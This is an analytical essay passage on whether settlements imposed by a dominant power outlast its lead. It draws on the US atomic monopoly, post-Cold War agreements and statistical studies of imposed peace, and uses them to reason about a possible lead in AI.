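The American arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly. The table compares the official count in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with the higher count in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Warheads (Department of Energy) | Warheads (Gartner) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
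| 1945 | 2 | 6 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Talks on international control |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Rigged election in Poland |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Blockade ends; first Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | Korean War begins |

Even the lower count overstates what the air force could have used at short notice. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs and no complete weapons. President Truman learned the number only that April, and it shocked him. Ordinary bombers could not carry an atomic bomb, and in 1948 the air force had only about thirty B-29s modified to carry one.

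American officials knew that the monopoly would end, though not when, and in 1946 they tried to replace it with permanent rules. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, proposed an international authority to control uranium mines and plants that could make bomb material everywhere. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, the committee had kept quiet about enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He announced the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

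The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own plan, under which all countries would stop making atomic weapons and destroy the ones they had. Only the United States had any, so it would have had to disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as international control took hold, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records the Soviet argument that no fair negotiation was possible while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce other countries into accepting the plan. Neither government was willing to go first.

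Stalin's cables from that autumn, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that he paid close attention to appearances. In October one of his scientific advisers complained that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification at all. In November Molotov suggested proposing permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved. They could have done this without thinking agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. At the end of 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then made the vote meaningless. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would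 never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They report that the American administration had itself lost hope in the plan by the middle of 1946, so it is hard to say how long the plan would have lasted if the Soviet Union had accepted it. The episode does show that the leader needed its rival's consent to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules, unless it was prepared to use force.

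Stalin was careful not to let the bomb make him look weak. American officials had hoped it would make the Soviet Union more pliable at the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, in London in September 1945, but they found it more stubborn. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness", Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Over the next three years, communists took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Iran is the best candidate for an American success. Soviet troops stayed there past an agreed deadline in March 1946 and then left. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and Stalin had also been promised an oil concession before he withdrew.

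Berlin was the most serious test. In July 1948, a few weeks into the blockade, Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States would defend the city with atomic weapons if necessary. The aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and Soviet spies in Washington and in the British atomic project may well have told Stalin so. He kept the roads closed for another ten months, though his forces let the airlift through. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming open to intimidation. That fits Berlin well, and it means the atomic monopoly may have helped keep Western troops in the city without getting the Americans anything new.

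### Why the Americans did not use the monopoly

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. A board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended in December 1947 that the country redefine aggression so that it could strike an enemy preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs when they sent the report to the White House, noting that such a change was for the president to decide. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds the idea widespread among officers, who saw bombing first as the only real defence against bombers. Preventive war never became policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that you don't "prevent" anything by war except peace, and in 1950 the air force's chief of staff dismissed General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after he recommended preventive war to an interviewer.

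Some civilians also supported the idea. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who reasoned that way, and gives a moral aversion to starting wars as the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. That must be part of the answer, but military planners also doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949, according to Gentile, a committee working for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and perhaps unite the population behind its government. The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that Soviet armies would overrun most of Western Europe anyway, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa.

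The Soviet Union had a deterrent before it had an atomic bomb. Its army could take Paris, and the Americans had no quick way to stop it. This threatened America's allies more than America itself, but a government trying to keep those allies could hardly treat the threat as minor.

A larger arsenal should have made American leaders bolder if they had held back mainly out of weakness, and less so if their reasons were moral. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) contains some evidence that the size of the arsenal mattered. He describes how American officials after 1949 saw their nuclear lead shrinking and argued over whether to exploit it while it lasted. He says they were very cautious in the winter of 1950, when they felt weak, and readier to escalate the Korean War by 1953, when they had about four times as many warheads. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered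 in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. His government ruled out preventive war the following year. Moral reluctance evidently persisted even with a much larger arsenal, though the temptation to go to war was stronger.

Other evidence comes from after the monopoly ended. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) disputes the common belief that having more nuclear weapons than an opponent gives a state leverage. It examines four crises, from Cuba in 1962 to the Indian–Pakistani fighting at Kargil in 1999. In all four, both sides already had some ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the crises are poor guides to a true monopoly. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) writes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every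 later American technical advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, and that the Americans never managed to take advantage of their superiority while it lasted.

Some terms set during the American nuclear monopoly lasted, but mostly those between friendly states. Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, four months before the first Soviet test, and Holloway thinks the bomb gave the Americans the confidence to commit themselves to Western Europe. The alliance is now seventy-seven years old. Most members had asked for the American commitment, so the United States did not need to coerce them into signing.

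### How a lead in AI would compare

A lead in AI might resemble the atomic monopoly in some ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that in the 1940s a new technology arrived amid great uncertainty about its effects, states competed over it, and influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up the monopoly. Although this is only one case, they study it because great powers have rarely discussed avoiding an arms race in this way. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) presents the case as a warning, because the bomb gave the United States great influence for four years, and then an arms race brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been.

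The atomic bomb had little use except destruction. It could not find the Soviet Union's secret laboratories or occupy Moscow, and nobody could use it without killing a great many civilians. Some writers imagine that an AI system far more capable than any human would be useful against a much wider range of targets. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions the possibility of a capability that breaks through cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. If such a capability existed and killed few people, the moral and military objections that restrained Truman would be much weaker. Whether it could exist, and whether it would work against a nuclear-armed state, is disputed. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a foolproof offensive weapon in the hands of one great power or coalition could upset its forecast of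 fairly peaceful change, but considers this unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads so quickly.

An AI leader's arsenal would also grow differently. The United States took four years to get from two warheads to 170, largely because bomb material was hard to make. A developer can copy a trained AI model in minutes, but it needs chips and electricity to run the copies, and it still has to find a way to turn them into power over other countries. The Modern War Institute article cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who argues that electricity and other general technologies took decades to spread through economies, and that absorbing a technology has often mattered more than inventing it. A leader in AI might therefore go through a period like the one the United States was in during 1946, when it had the invention but very little to threaten anyone with.

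In 1949 paper filters on American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. Some senior officials refused to believe the result, but Truman announced the explosion within weeks. Comparable evidence of a rival's progress in AI is hard to imagine. A government might not know that a rival had passed it, or might wrongly believe that it had pulled ahead, and either mistake would make it harder to agree on terms that reflected who was stronger.

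Zaidi and Dafoe also note that nuclear weapons stop adding much once a state can be sure of retaliating, whereas nobody can yet see a similar plateau for AI. Stalin needed only a usable arsenal, not one that matched America's, but a rival in AI might have to keep up continuously. This is the strongest reason to think that the atomic case understates what a lasting AI lead could do. On the other hand, an AI lead may be harder to protect, because private companies do most of the work and people all over the world publish and copy it. The Manhattan Project belonged to a government that could keep its factories secret, and the Soviet Union still got the bomb several years earlier than the CIA had expected.

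### Agreements with Russia after 1991

After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States had by far the largest economy, and by the late 1990s it spent more on its armed forces than the next several countries combined. It did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons. But Russia was poor, its army lost a war in Chechnya in 1996, and for some years its government could do little to refuse what the United States and its allies wanted.

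Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, although Russia kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to hand over the warheads and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. The Americans insisted on "assurances" rather than guarantees, because a guarantee might have obliged them to send troops. The signatories also promised to consult each other if questions arose about these commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

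The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and when the other three signatories of the Budapest Memorandum met to consult, the Russian foreign minister refused to join them. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, which the memorandum did not require, but no troops. Ukraine has remained without nuclear weapons because rearming would be slow and dangerous, whereas Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders depended on Russia continuing to want to keep it, or on somebody making Russia comply.

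The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, before the period of American preponderance. It was meant to remove the danger of a surprise attack, and it set equal ceilings for the two blocs, including 20,000 tanks each. The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty came into force, but the parties carried it out anyway, destroying more than 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other heavy weapons and letting one another's inspectors count the rest. The treaty still counted Poland's tanks toward the Russian side's allowance, which made no sense once Poland had joined NATO. The parties adapted the treaty in 1999, but NATO countries refused to ratify the new version until Russia took its troops out of Georgia and Moldova. Russia, much richer by then from oil and gas, stopped observing the treaty in December 2007 and left it in November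 2023. The NATO members that belonged to it suspended their participation in response.

In the NATO–Russia Founding Act, signed in Paris in May 1997, NATO and Russia declared that they no longer regarded each other as adversaries and promised to respect the borders of all states. NATO, which was about to admit its first members from the old Warsaw Pact, said it had no plans to put nuclear weapons on their territory and, in the security conditions then foreseeable, would not permanently station substantial combat forces there. The Act was a political declaration, so no court could enforce it. After 2014 NATO sent battlegroups to Poland and the Baltic states but rotated the soldiers in and out, partly to avoid breaching the Act's wording. Nobody has formally cancelled the Act, but since 2022 most allies have stopped worrying about its wording, and Germany is now building up a permanent brigade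 in Lithuania.

Russia was the first to use force against a neighbour's borders in breach of these agreements. Russian governments begin the story earlier, with NATO's 1999 air war against Serbia, which the Security Council had not authorised and which came less than two years after the Founding Act. They also point to the United States' withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited defences against nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had made that treaty as balanced rivals, and it lasted thirty years. The United States dropped it when it was the stronger power and Russia could do little except complain.

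These terms lapsed while the United States was still far ahead, because it was not willing to fight for them. In 2014 the Russian economy was about an eighth the size of the American one, and American military spending was several times Russia's. But Russia was strong enough around Ukraine to act there, had nuclear weapons to discourage anyone from intervening, and cared far more about Crimea than the Americans did.

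### Three agreements with wider support

The Dayton Agreement ended the war in Bosnia in 1995. After NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces, American negotiators kept the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia on an air base in Ohio for three weeks until they accepted a single Bosnian state with two largely separate parts, one run mainly by Serbs and the other by Bosniaks and Croats. About 60,000 troops under NATO command arrived to enforce the terms, and the fighting has not resumed.

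Foreign enforcement has never stopped either. A European Union force took over from NATO's in 2004, and the Security Council has to renew its mandate every year, which Russia could veto. An international official called the High Representative can impose laws and remove politicians from office. In 2025 a Bosnian court barred Milorad Dodik, the president of the Serb part, from politics for six years for defying this official's decisions. The same year the Serb part's parliament passed laws to keep Bosnia's state police and courts out of its territory, and later repealed them. Dayton has outlasted direct American enforcement by more than twenty years, which is evidence that other countries can take over enforcing a dominant power's terms when they want them kept. There is no evidence yet on what would happen if all the foreign enforcers left.

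The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of twenty-five years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. Almost all of them agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five that had tested them before 1967 promise to work towards disarmament. At a conference in New York in May 1995, the United States campaigned for an indefinite extension, which the conference adopted without a vote. Countries without nuclear weapons could then no longer threaten not to renew the treaty. In return, the nuclear powers agreed, among other things, to finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests. They finished it in 1996, but the United States Senate refused to ratify it in 1999.

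The extension has still held. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but no other member has openly left, and the great majority still say they want the treaty. Russia and China have their own reasons to keep it, since it recognises them as nuclear powers and discourages their neighbours from building nuclear weapons. Of the six agreements, this one probably does best on the withdrawal question, but Japan, South Korea and Germany gave up the bomb partly because the United States promised to protect them. Polls in South Korea regularly find a majority in favour of building nuclear weapons.

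Under the World Trade Organization's predecessor, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When the WTO opened in January 1995, rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. Losers could appeal to a seven-member Appellate Body, and for about twenty years most of them obeyed the result. American officials had pushed hard for binding rulings, and the United States won many cases. But it also lost some over its own trade restrictions, and administrations of both parties came to think that the Appellate Body was inventing obligations that members had never accepted.

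Appointing a judge to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body requires every member's agreement. From 2017 the United States blocked all appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no judges. The United States did this in 2023, after losing cases over its steel tariffs. The European Union, China, Canada, Japan and others have set up their own appeals arrangement, which covers only the members that join it.

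The United States abandoned its own terms at the World Trade Organization, and no rival had to grow strong first. The rule requiring every member's agreement let it stop the Appellate Body from working by withholding its consent. A consent rule has the opposite effect on the United Nations Charter, which is protected from any amendment that a permanent member refuses to ratify. The Appellate Body is an awkward case for Ikenberry's account of American self-restraint, because the United States found the limits irksome and escaped them with little immediate harm to itself.

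### How much the two periods can show

Counting successes and failures among these six agreements would be misleading. Three of the failures involve the same country and much the same quarrel, so they are closer to one observation than three. It would also be easy to choose agreements that have held up better. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and the United States and Russia have both destroyed the stocks they declared, although investigators have since found that chemical weapons were used in Syria and against opponents of the Russian government. The borders of the new Central Asian states have also mostly held.

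The two periods also had more in common than American strength. In both, the United States was a democracy that wanted to keep its allies and whose voters had other concerns. The Soviet army could hurt it in the first period, and Russian missiles could in the second. Neither period is therefore an example of a decisive strategic advantage, which no actor has ever had. But both are tests of the assumption that a very large lead is enough to set terms and keep them. That assumption failed at once against Stalin, and within about twenty years against Vladimir Putin.

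These two periods refute the strictest version, with no exceptions, of the claim that terms set by a dominant state last only as long as its dominance. Some of the terms broke down while the United States was still well ahead, and Dayton survived a change of enforcer. But two periods are too few to show how often such terms outlast the lead.

### Does preponderance keep the peace?

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether a world with one dominant state is stable. By "stable" they have mostly meant peaceful and long-lasting. Kenneth Waltz, who had credited the balance between two powers with preventing open war between them during the Cold War, expected one state's dominance to be short-lived. He reasoned that unbalanced power makes other states uneasy, and that they would build up their strength until they had restored a balance.

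William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). Great wars had often begun as contests over leadership, and he argued that no state would start such a contest when the leader was obvious. Weaker great powers would also have less reason to fight one another, because the leader could settle their quarrels or take a side. He thought the arrangement could last as long as the Cold War had. The United States led in economic, military and technological power at once, which no earlier leader had done, and an ocean separated it from every possible challenger. A country such as China or Russia that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it threatened the United States, and they would side with the Americans.

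Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12) that the United States had spent thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War fighting. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. He blamed the structure of the system as much as the choices of presidents. During the Cold War, a small state in trouble with one superpower could look to the other for help. With only one great power left, a government that Washington disliked had nobody to turn to. It had strong reasons to resist or to acquire nuclear weapons, and the United States would try to stop it from acquiring them. If the United States withdrew from a region instead, the states there might fight each other.

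Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right. Wohlforth was writing mainly about war between great powers, and there has been none since 1991. Monteiro was writing mainly about wars between the leader and much weaker states, such as Iraq and Serbia, and about fighting among the weak. Russia's war in Ukraine is harder to explain, because on Wohlforth's view a leader with an overwhelming lead should have been able to discourage it. Some scholars answer that the United States had lost that lead by then and that China was the obvious new rival. Wohlforth disagrees, and argued with Stephen Brooks in 2023 that American dominance had weakened but that no other state was close to matching it. If they are right, a unipolar world can contain a large war of conquest on the border of the leader's own alliance.

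The part of Monteiro's argument that matters most for whether terms last is about how dominance affects states outside the leader's protection. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow its government. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare the country for invasion, and North Korea has kept its own nuclear weapons.

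## Do imposed settlements last longer than negotiated ones?

A handful of agreements from the 1990s can't show how often a dominant state's terms outlive its dominance, but political scientists have also compared armed disputes since 1816 that ended on dictated terms with those that ended in a bargain, to see which pairs of states went back to fighting sooner. Most who make this comparison find that peace lasts longer after dictated terms. This is evidence against the view that only balanced rivals can make a lasting settlement. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that an imposed settlement lasts only as long as the imposer's lead, because a state strong enough to dictate terms usually stays strong for a good while afterwards.

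In 1984 the political scientist Zeev Maoz tested two opposing views on disputes from 1816 to 1976. The evidence favoured "peace by empire", the view that a winner secures the longest peace by imposing whatever terms suit it, since the loser can do little about them. The other view, "prudence in victory", is that a winner does better to show restraint, because a loser who can live with the terms has less reason to renew the dispute.

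Researchers have since sorted disputes by whether the settlement was imposed or negotiated. A signature doesn't distinguish the two, because both sides generally accept the terms either way. Many disputes end with no settlement at all.

### How to measure the length of a peace

The simplest method is to record whether each peace broke down, as a zero or a one, and estimate which conditions made breakdown more likely. As Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, explains, this is not enough for someone who also wants to know how long the peace lasted. For that, researchers use survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after a treatment. It estimates the hazard, which here is the chance that a peace will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. The most common version, the Cox model, takes this form:

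h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the ordinary risk *t* years after the dispute, and *x* is 1 for an imposed settlement and 0 otherwise. The researcher estimates β from the data. If exp(β) is 0.5, an imposed settlement halves the risk in every year. As a made-up example, if the ordinary risk were 4 per cent a year, peace would last twenty years in about 44 per cent of cases, compared with about 67 per cent at half the risk. The method can also include a peace that is still holding when the data end, by treating it as having lasted at least that long.

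This basic model assumes that a condition changes the risk by the same proportion in the thirtieth year as in the first. Anyone who wants to know whether dominance must continue has to drop that assumption, and can do so by adding a term that grows with time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx + γx ln t)

If β were −1.6 and γ were 0.5, the risk would be about a fifth of the ordinary level in the first year and two fifths in the fourth. By the twenty-fifth year the protection would be gone. If γ were close to zero, the protection would barely wear off.

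### Why dictated terms might do better

Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush argued in 2003 that peace is easier to keep after an imposed settlement because the winner has what it wanted and only the loser, who still wants to change the terms, needs deterring. After a negotiated settlement, each side has usually given up something it still wants, so each has to deter the other. They found that peace did last longer after imposed settlements than after negotiated ones or none.

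On their account, mutual deterrence is the less stable arrangement, which is the opposite of what the comparison with 1945 suggests. But in their theory the peace still depends on the winner's threat to punish the loser. If the winner became too weak to do so, nothing in the theory would restrain the loser. Their result is therefore consistent with the view that a leader's terms last only as long as its lead.

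Other scholars had argued that whether peace lasts depends mainly on who won the dispute, and that the settlement is secondary. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, analyzed both factors together, using 2,973 militarized disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats and displays of force to full wars. The type of settlement was an important predictor of renewed conflict, and imposed settlements were the most stable. The outcome had no significant effect once the analysis included the settlement. A state that wins without imposing a settlement should therefore not expect a longer peace than one that fought to a draw.

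Timothy Peterson and Quackenbush then looked at trade between former enemies from 1885 to 2000. They again found imposed settlements the most peaceful. Trade made renewed conflict less likely after an imposed settlement, but had no overall effect after a negotiated settlement or where there was none. Trade might therefore help hold a leader's terms in place while it was still ahead. In more than a third of the years they examined after imposed settlements, the winner relied more on the trade than the loser did. Their comparison doesn't show whether trade would go on protecting the peace after the winner had declined.

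*From conflict to cooperation*, a University of Missouri dissertation, finds that imposed settlements lead to more stable alliances, with one exception. When former enemies become allies, a negotiated settlement is better at preventing new conflict between them.

### Puppets and democracies

The most useful study for the withdrawal question is *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008), which covers every period of peace after a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when the war had ended in foreign-imposed regime change, in which one country replaces another's government. This result held up when tested against other explanations, including international institutions, third-party intervention, earlier conflicts and changes in the balance of power after the war.

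The protection wore off over time where the victor had installed a puppet, a ruler who owed his position to the victor, but it did not wear off where the victor had installed a democracy.

Hashimoto's review of later work, *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (2017), explains why puppet governments disappoint the states that install them. Leaders change on both sides, the two governments' interests drift apart, and old disputes return without democratic institutions to contain them. He cites Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to show how fragile such a pact can be. Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow the Congolese government in 1997. The next year Kabila ordered Rwandan troops out of the country, and within weeks Rwanda was backing a rebellion against him.

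If imposed terms could rest only on the power of whoever imposed them, the protection against renewed war should fade as defeated countries recovered, whatever kind of government they had. It fades under puppet governments but not under democracies, presumably because voters and parties in a democracy acquire their own reasons to keep the peace, which don't depend on a foreign government's favour. This is the best statistical evidence against the view that a settlement made under dominance lasts only as long as the dominance.

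Lo and colleagues found that the peace didn't depend on the victor's hand-picked ruler staying in office. It is harder to say whether it depended on the victor staying powerful. The United States was the strongest country in the world throughout the second half of the period they studied, and it kept troops in West Germany and Japan, the best-known imposed democracies. A protective effect that doesn't fade during forty years of American supremacy might still fade after that supremacy ends.

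Installing a lasting democracy is also difficult. Downes and Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, write that optimists point to West Germany and Japan, while pessimists consider those two outliers and Iraq and Afghanistan more typical. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a policy brief also from International Security, concludes that countries which experience such interventions become little more democratic on average, and recommends changing institutions instead of only removing a leader. Reiter (2011), in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, wrote that eight years after the invasion of Iraq, oil had not quickly restored prosperity there and religious divisions had slowed the building of democratic institutions. An actor with a decisive AI lead could therefore try to make its terms outlast the leaders it favours by installing democratic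 institutions, but such attempts have usually failed.

### When regime change doesn't bring peace

Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2016. They studied relations between interveners and targets from 1816 to 2000, whether or not the two had just been at war. According to Hashimoto's review, they found that interveners who only replaced a leader had more disputes with the target over the next five or ten years, while those who also changed its institutions had neither more nor fewer. Restoring a deposed leader reduced disputes, and they give France's interventions in Gabon in 1964 and the Comoros in 1995 as examples. Covert operations of every type made relations worse, and 32 of the 57 covert attempts on their list failed.

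Hashimoto co-wrote the 2008 study, so he was not a neutral reviewer, but he gives specific reasons for caution. Where regime change appeared to cause more conflict, the increase was only 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year, and many of the results were fragile. He interprets the results as showing that regime change had virtually no effect on conflict between intervener and target. Downes and O'Rourke had 95 successful overt regime changes but no list of failed overt attempts. They also discarded hundreds of thousands of observations of pairs of states that neither shared a border nor included a major power.

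His most serious objection for this question is about time. Downes and O'Rourke assumed that the effects of regime change last ten years at most, so their study could miss a benefit that lasts for generations or a peace that collapses in the fifteenth year, when a puppet's successor takes over. Finding out whether terms outlast a leader's supremacy requires studying a longer period.

The two studies can both be right. After a war, a victor who replaces the defeated government may remove the people who would have started the next war. When an intervener stages a coup in a country it has not been at war with, the new ruler inherits the same borders, neighbours and powerful domestic groups as the old one, and also has to show that he isn't a foreign agent. Terms set through an AI lead might be imposed without a war, in which case the less encouraging study would be more relevant.

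### Agreements, pressure and changes in power

Peace can last even when neither side dictates the terms. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, used survival analysis to test whether peace agreements merely reflect how likely the two sides already were to fight again. She controlled for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and the relative strength of the two sides, among other factors, and still found that stronger agreements lengthened peace. The measures that affected how long peace lasted included demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from third parties and joint commissions for settling disputes. These measures make attacking less attractive, make each side's intentions clearer and keep accidents from escalating.

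Lo and colleagues extended Fortna's data back to 1914, took account of regime change, and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect. It's hard to tell which of the two changes explains why their result differs from Fortna's. Both results could be right if strong agreements help mainly when neither side can replace the other's government. If a victor can, the wording of the ceasefire may matter much less than who governs the loser.

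Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that the terms of a settlement matter more than the mechanisms for enforcing them. If one side believes it could get better terms by fighting again, peace is precarious whatever the agreement contains. They found that ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently gone one way, so that both sides could see roughly what another war would bring.

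Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, compared the effects of different kinds of outside pressure on ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Because outside powers choose which wars to interfere in, she also compared ceasefires reached under pressure with the most similar ones reached without it, and the results held. Her explanation is that heavy pressure makes another war so unattractive that an unhappy side prefers to negotiate new terms. An AI leader that ordered two smaller countries to stop fighting would be a third party of this kind. Diplomatic pressure from it would probably do little good for long. A military threat might do more, although both countries would have to keep believing that the leader could carry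 it out.

The work that bears most directly on a lead that disappears is Suzanne Werner's from 1999. She argued that former enemies reopen a settlement when their relative power has changed since they made it, because the side that has gained expects to get better terms, and her evidence supported this. Terms made at the peak of one side's strength would be especially likely to be reopened, since that side's relative power will almost certainly fall. This fits the argument that a settlement made during an AI lead would last only as long as the lead. However, Werner was studying the risk of renewed war between two belligerents, and many of the terms an AI leader set might not be worth a war to anyone.

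*Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) compares limited defeats with absolute ones, in which a foreign power replaces the loser's government or the loser ceases to exist as a state. Absolute defeat made the loser less likely to use force later and shifted the force it did use away from the victor. The paper attributes the first effect to the loser's reduced capacity, which will probably recover, and the second to reduced hostility towards the victor. If that is right, a dominant power's terms could survive the recovery of countries it had defeated absolutely, though their other neighbours might be at risk.

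### The parallel with civil wars

Research on civil wars suggests the same, but also that it matters who wins. *Ending Civil Wars* (Toft 2010) compared how often civil wars since 1940 resumed after different kinds of ending.

| How the war ended | Wars | Resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory by either side | 81 | 10 | 12 per cent |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17 per cent |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6 per cent |
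| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22 per cent |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31 per cent |

Toft used a survival analysis that controlled for the death toll and the issues at stake, and found that a negotiated settlement raised the yearly risk of renewed war by almost 400 per cent, while a victory cut it by about 75 per cent. These large effects are estimated from few cases. Only five negotiated settlements failed, in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan. If two of them had held, the failure rate would have been 13 per cent, almost the same as for victories.

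*Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, a report for DFID, then Britain's development ministry, also concludes that peace lasts longer after military victories than after settlements. But it finds that peace lasts especially long after government victories, whereas Toft found rebel victories more stable. Its main conclusion is that the duration of peace is difficult to explain, since many of the factors it tested were not significant.

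Civil wars are a poor test of what happens when dominance ends, because the winner's dominance may last as long as the state does. The winner takes over the army, the police and the courts, and stays in the same country as the loser. A foreign victor usually goes home at some point, and the terms then have to last without its soldiers there to enforce them.

### What the comparisons leave out

These studies measure how long two states stay at peace, which is different from how long the terms of their settlement last. After the Versailles treaty of 1919, Germany stopped paying reparations in 1932, announced in 1935 that it was rearming, and sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, but Britain and France didn't go to war with it until 1939. Measured by years without war, the treaty lasted two decades, although much of it had stopped operating several years earlier. Studies that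 use lists of militarized disputes can instead understate how long terms last, because they count a minor clash as a failure of peace even if the border doesn't move.

The data on negotiated settlements have a related weakness. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, which set out to collect the terms of every formal settlement after a militarized dispute from 1816 to 2001, argues that earlier datasets recorded whether the two sides had negotiated but not whether they had resolved what they were fighting about. It identified 416 negotiated cases. If many of the other cases in those datasets were talks that left the main issue open, comparing them with imposed settlements would have been unfair, because an imposed settlement by definition decides something.

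Selection is a harder problem, because settlements aren't assigned to countries at random. States can usually dictate terms only when they are much stronger than the other side, and that difference in strength often lasts for decades. The long peace that follows may result more from this difference than from the imposed terms. France had to accept German terms in 1871 and didn't fight Germany again for forty-three years, but Germany remained stronger throughout, so we can learn very little from that peace about what would have happened if Germany had declined in 1890. Researchers try to adjust for relative strength, but the available measures, such as population, steel output and military spending, are crude.

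Studies of regime change have a selection problem that may work in the opposite direction. Governments overthrow their worst enemies, the countries they were most likely to fight anyway, so regime change could reduce conflict even if a study finds that it doesn't. Hashimoto points out that the nine or ten control variables in Downes and O'Rourke's study predicted conflict poorly, which makes it doubtful that they corrected for this problem.

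Few cases come close to total dominance, and some of those are missing from the data. Peterson and Quackenbush's sample excludes Germany and Japan after 1945, because the data don't count an occupied country without its own government as a state. Their result therefore doesn't depend on two famous successes, but it also doesn't cover the most complete imposed settlements of the last century. In datasets that do include such cases, one war can produce several observations. If the United States, Britain and France all defeat the same country and replace its government, a dataset of country pairs may count three long peaces, although all three depend on one settlement and one new regime.

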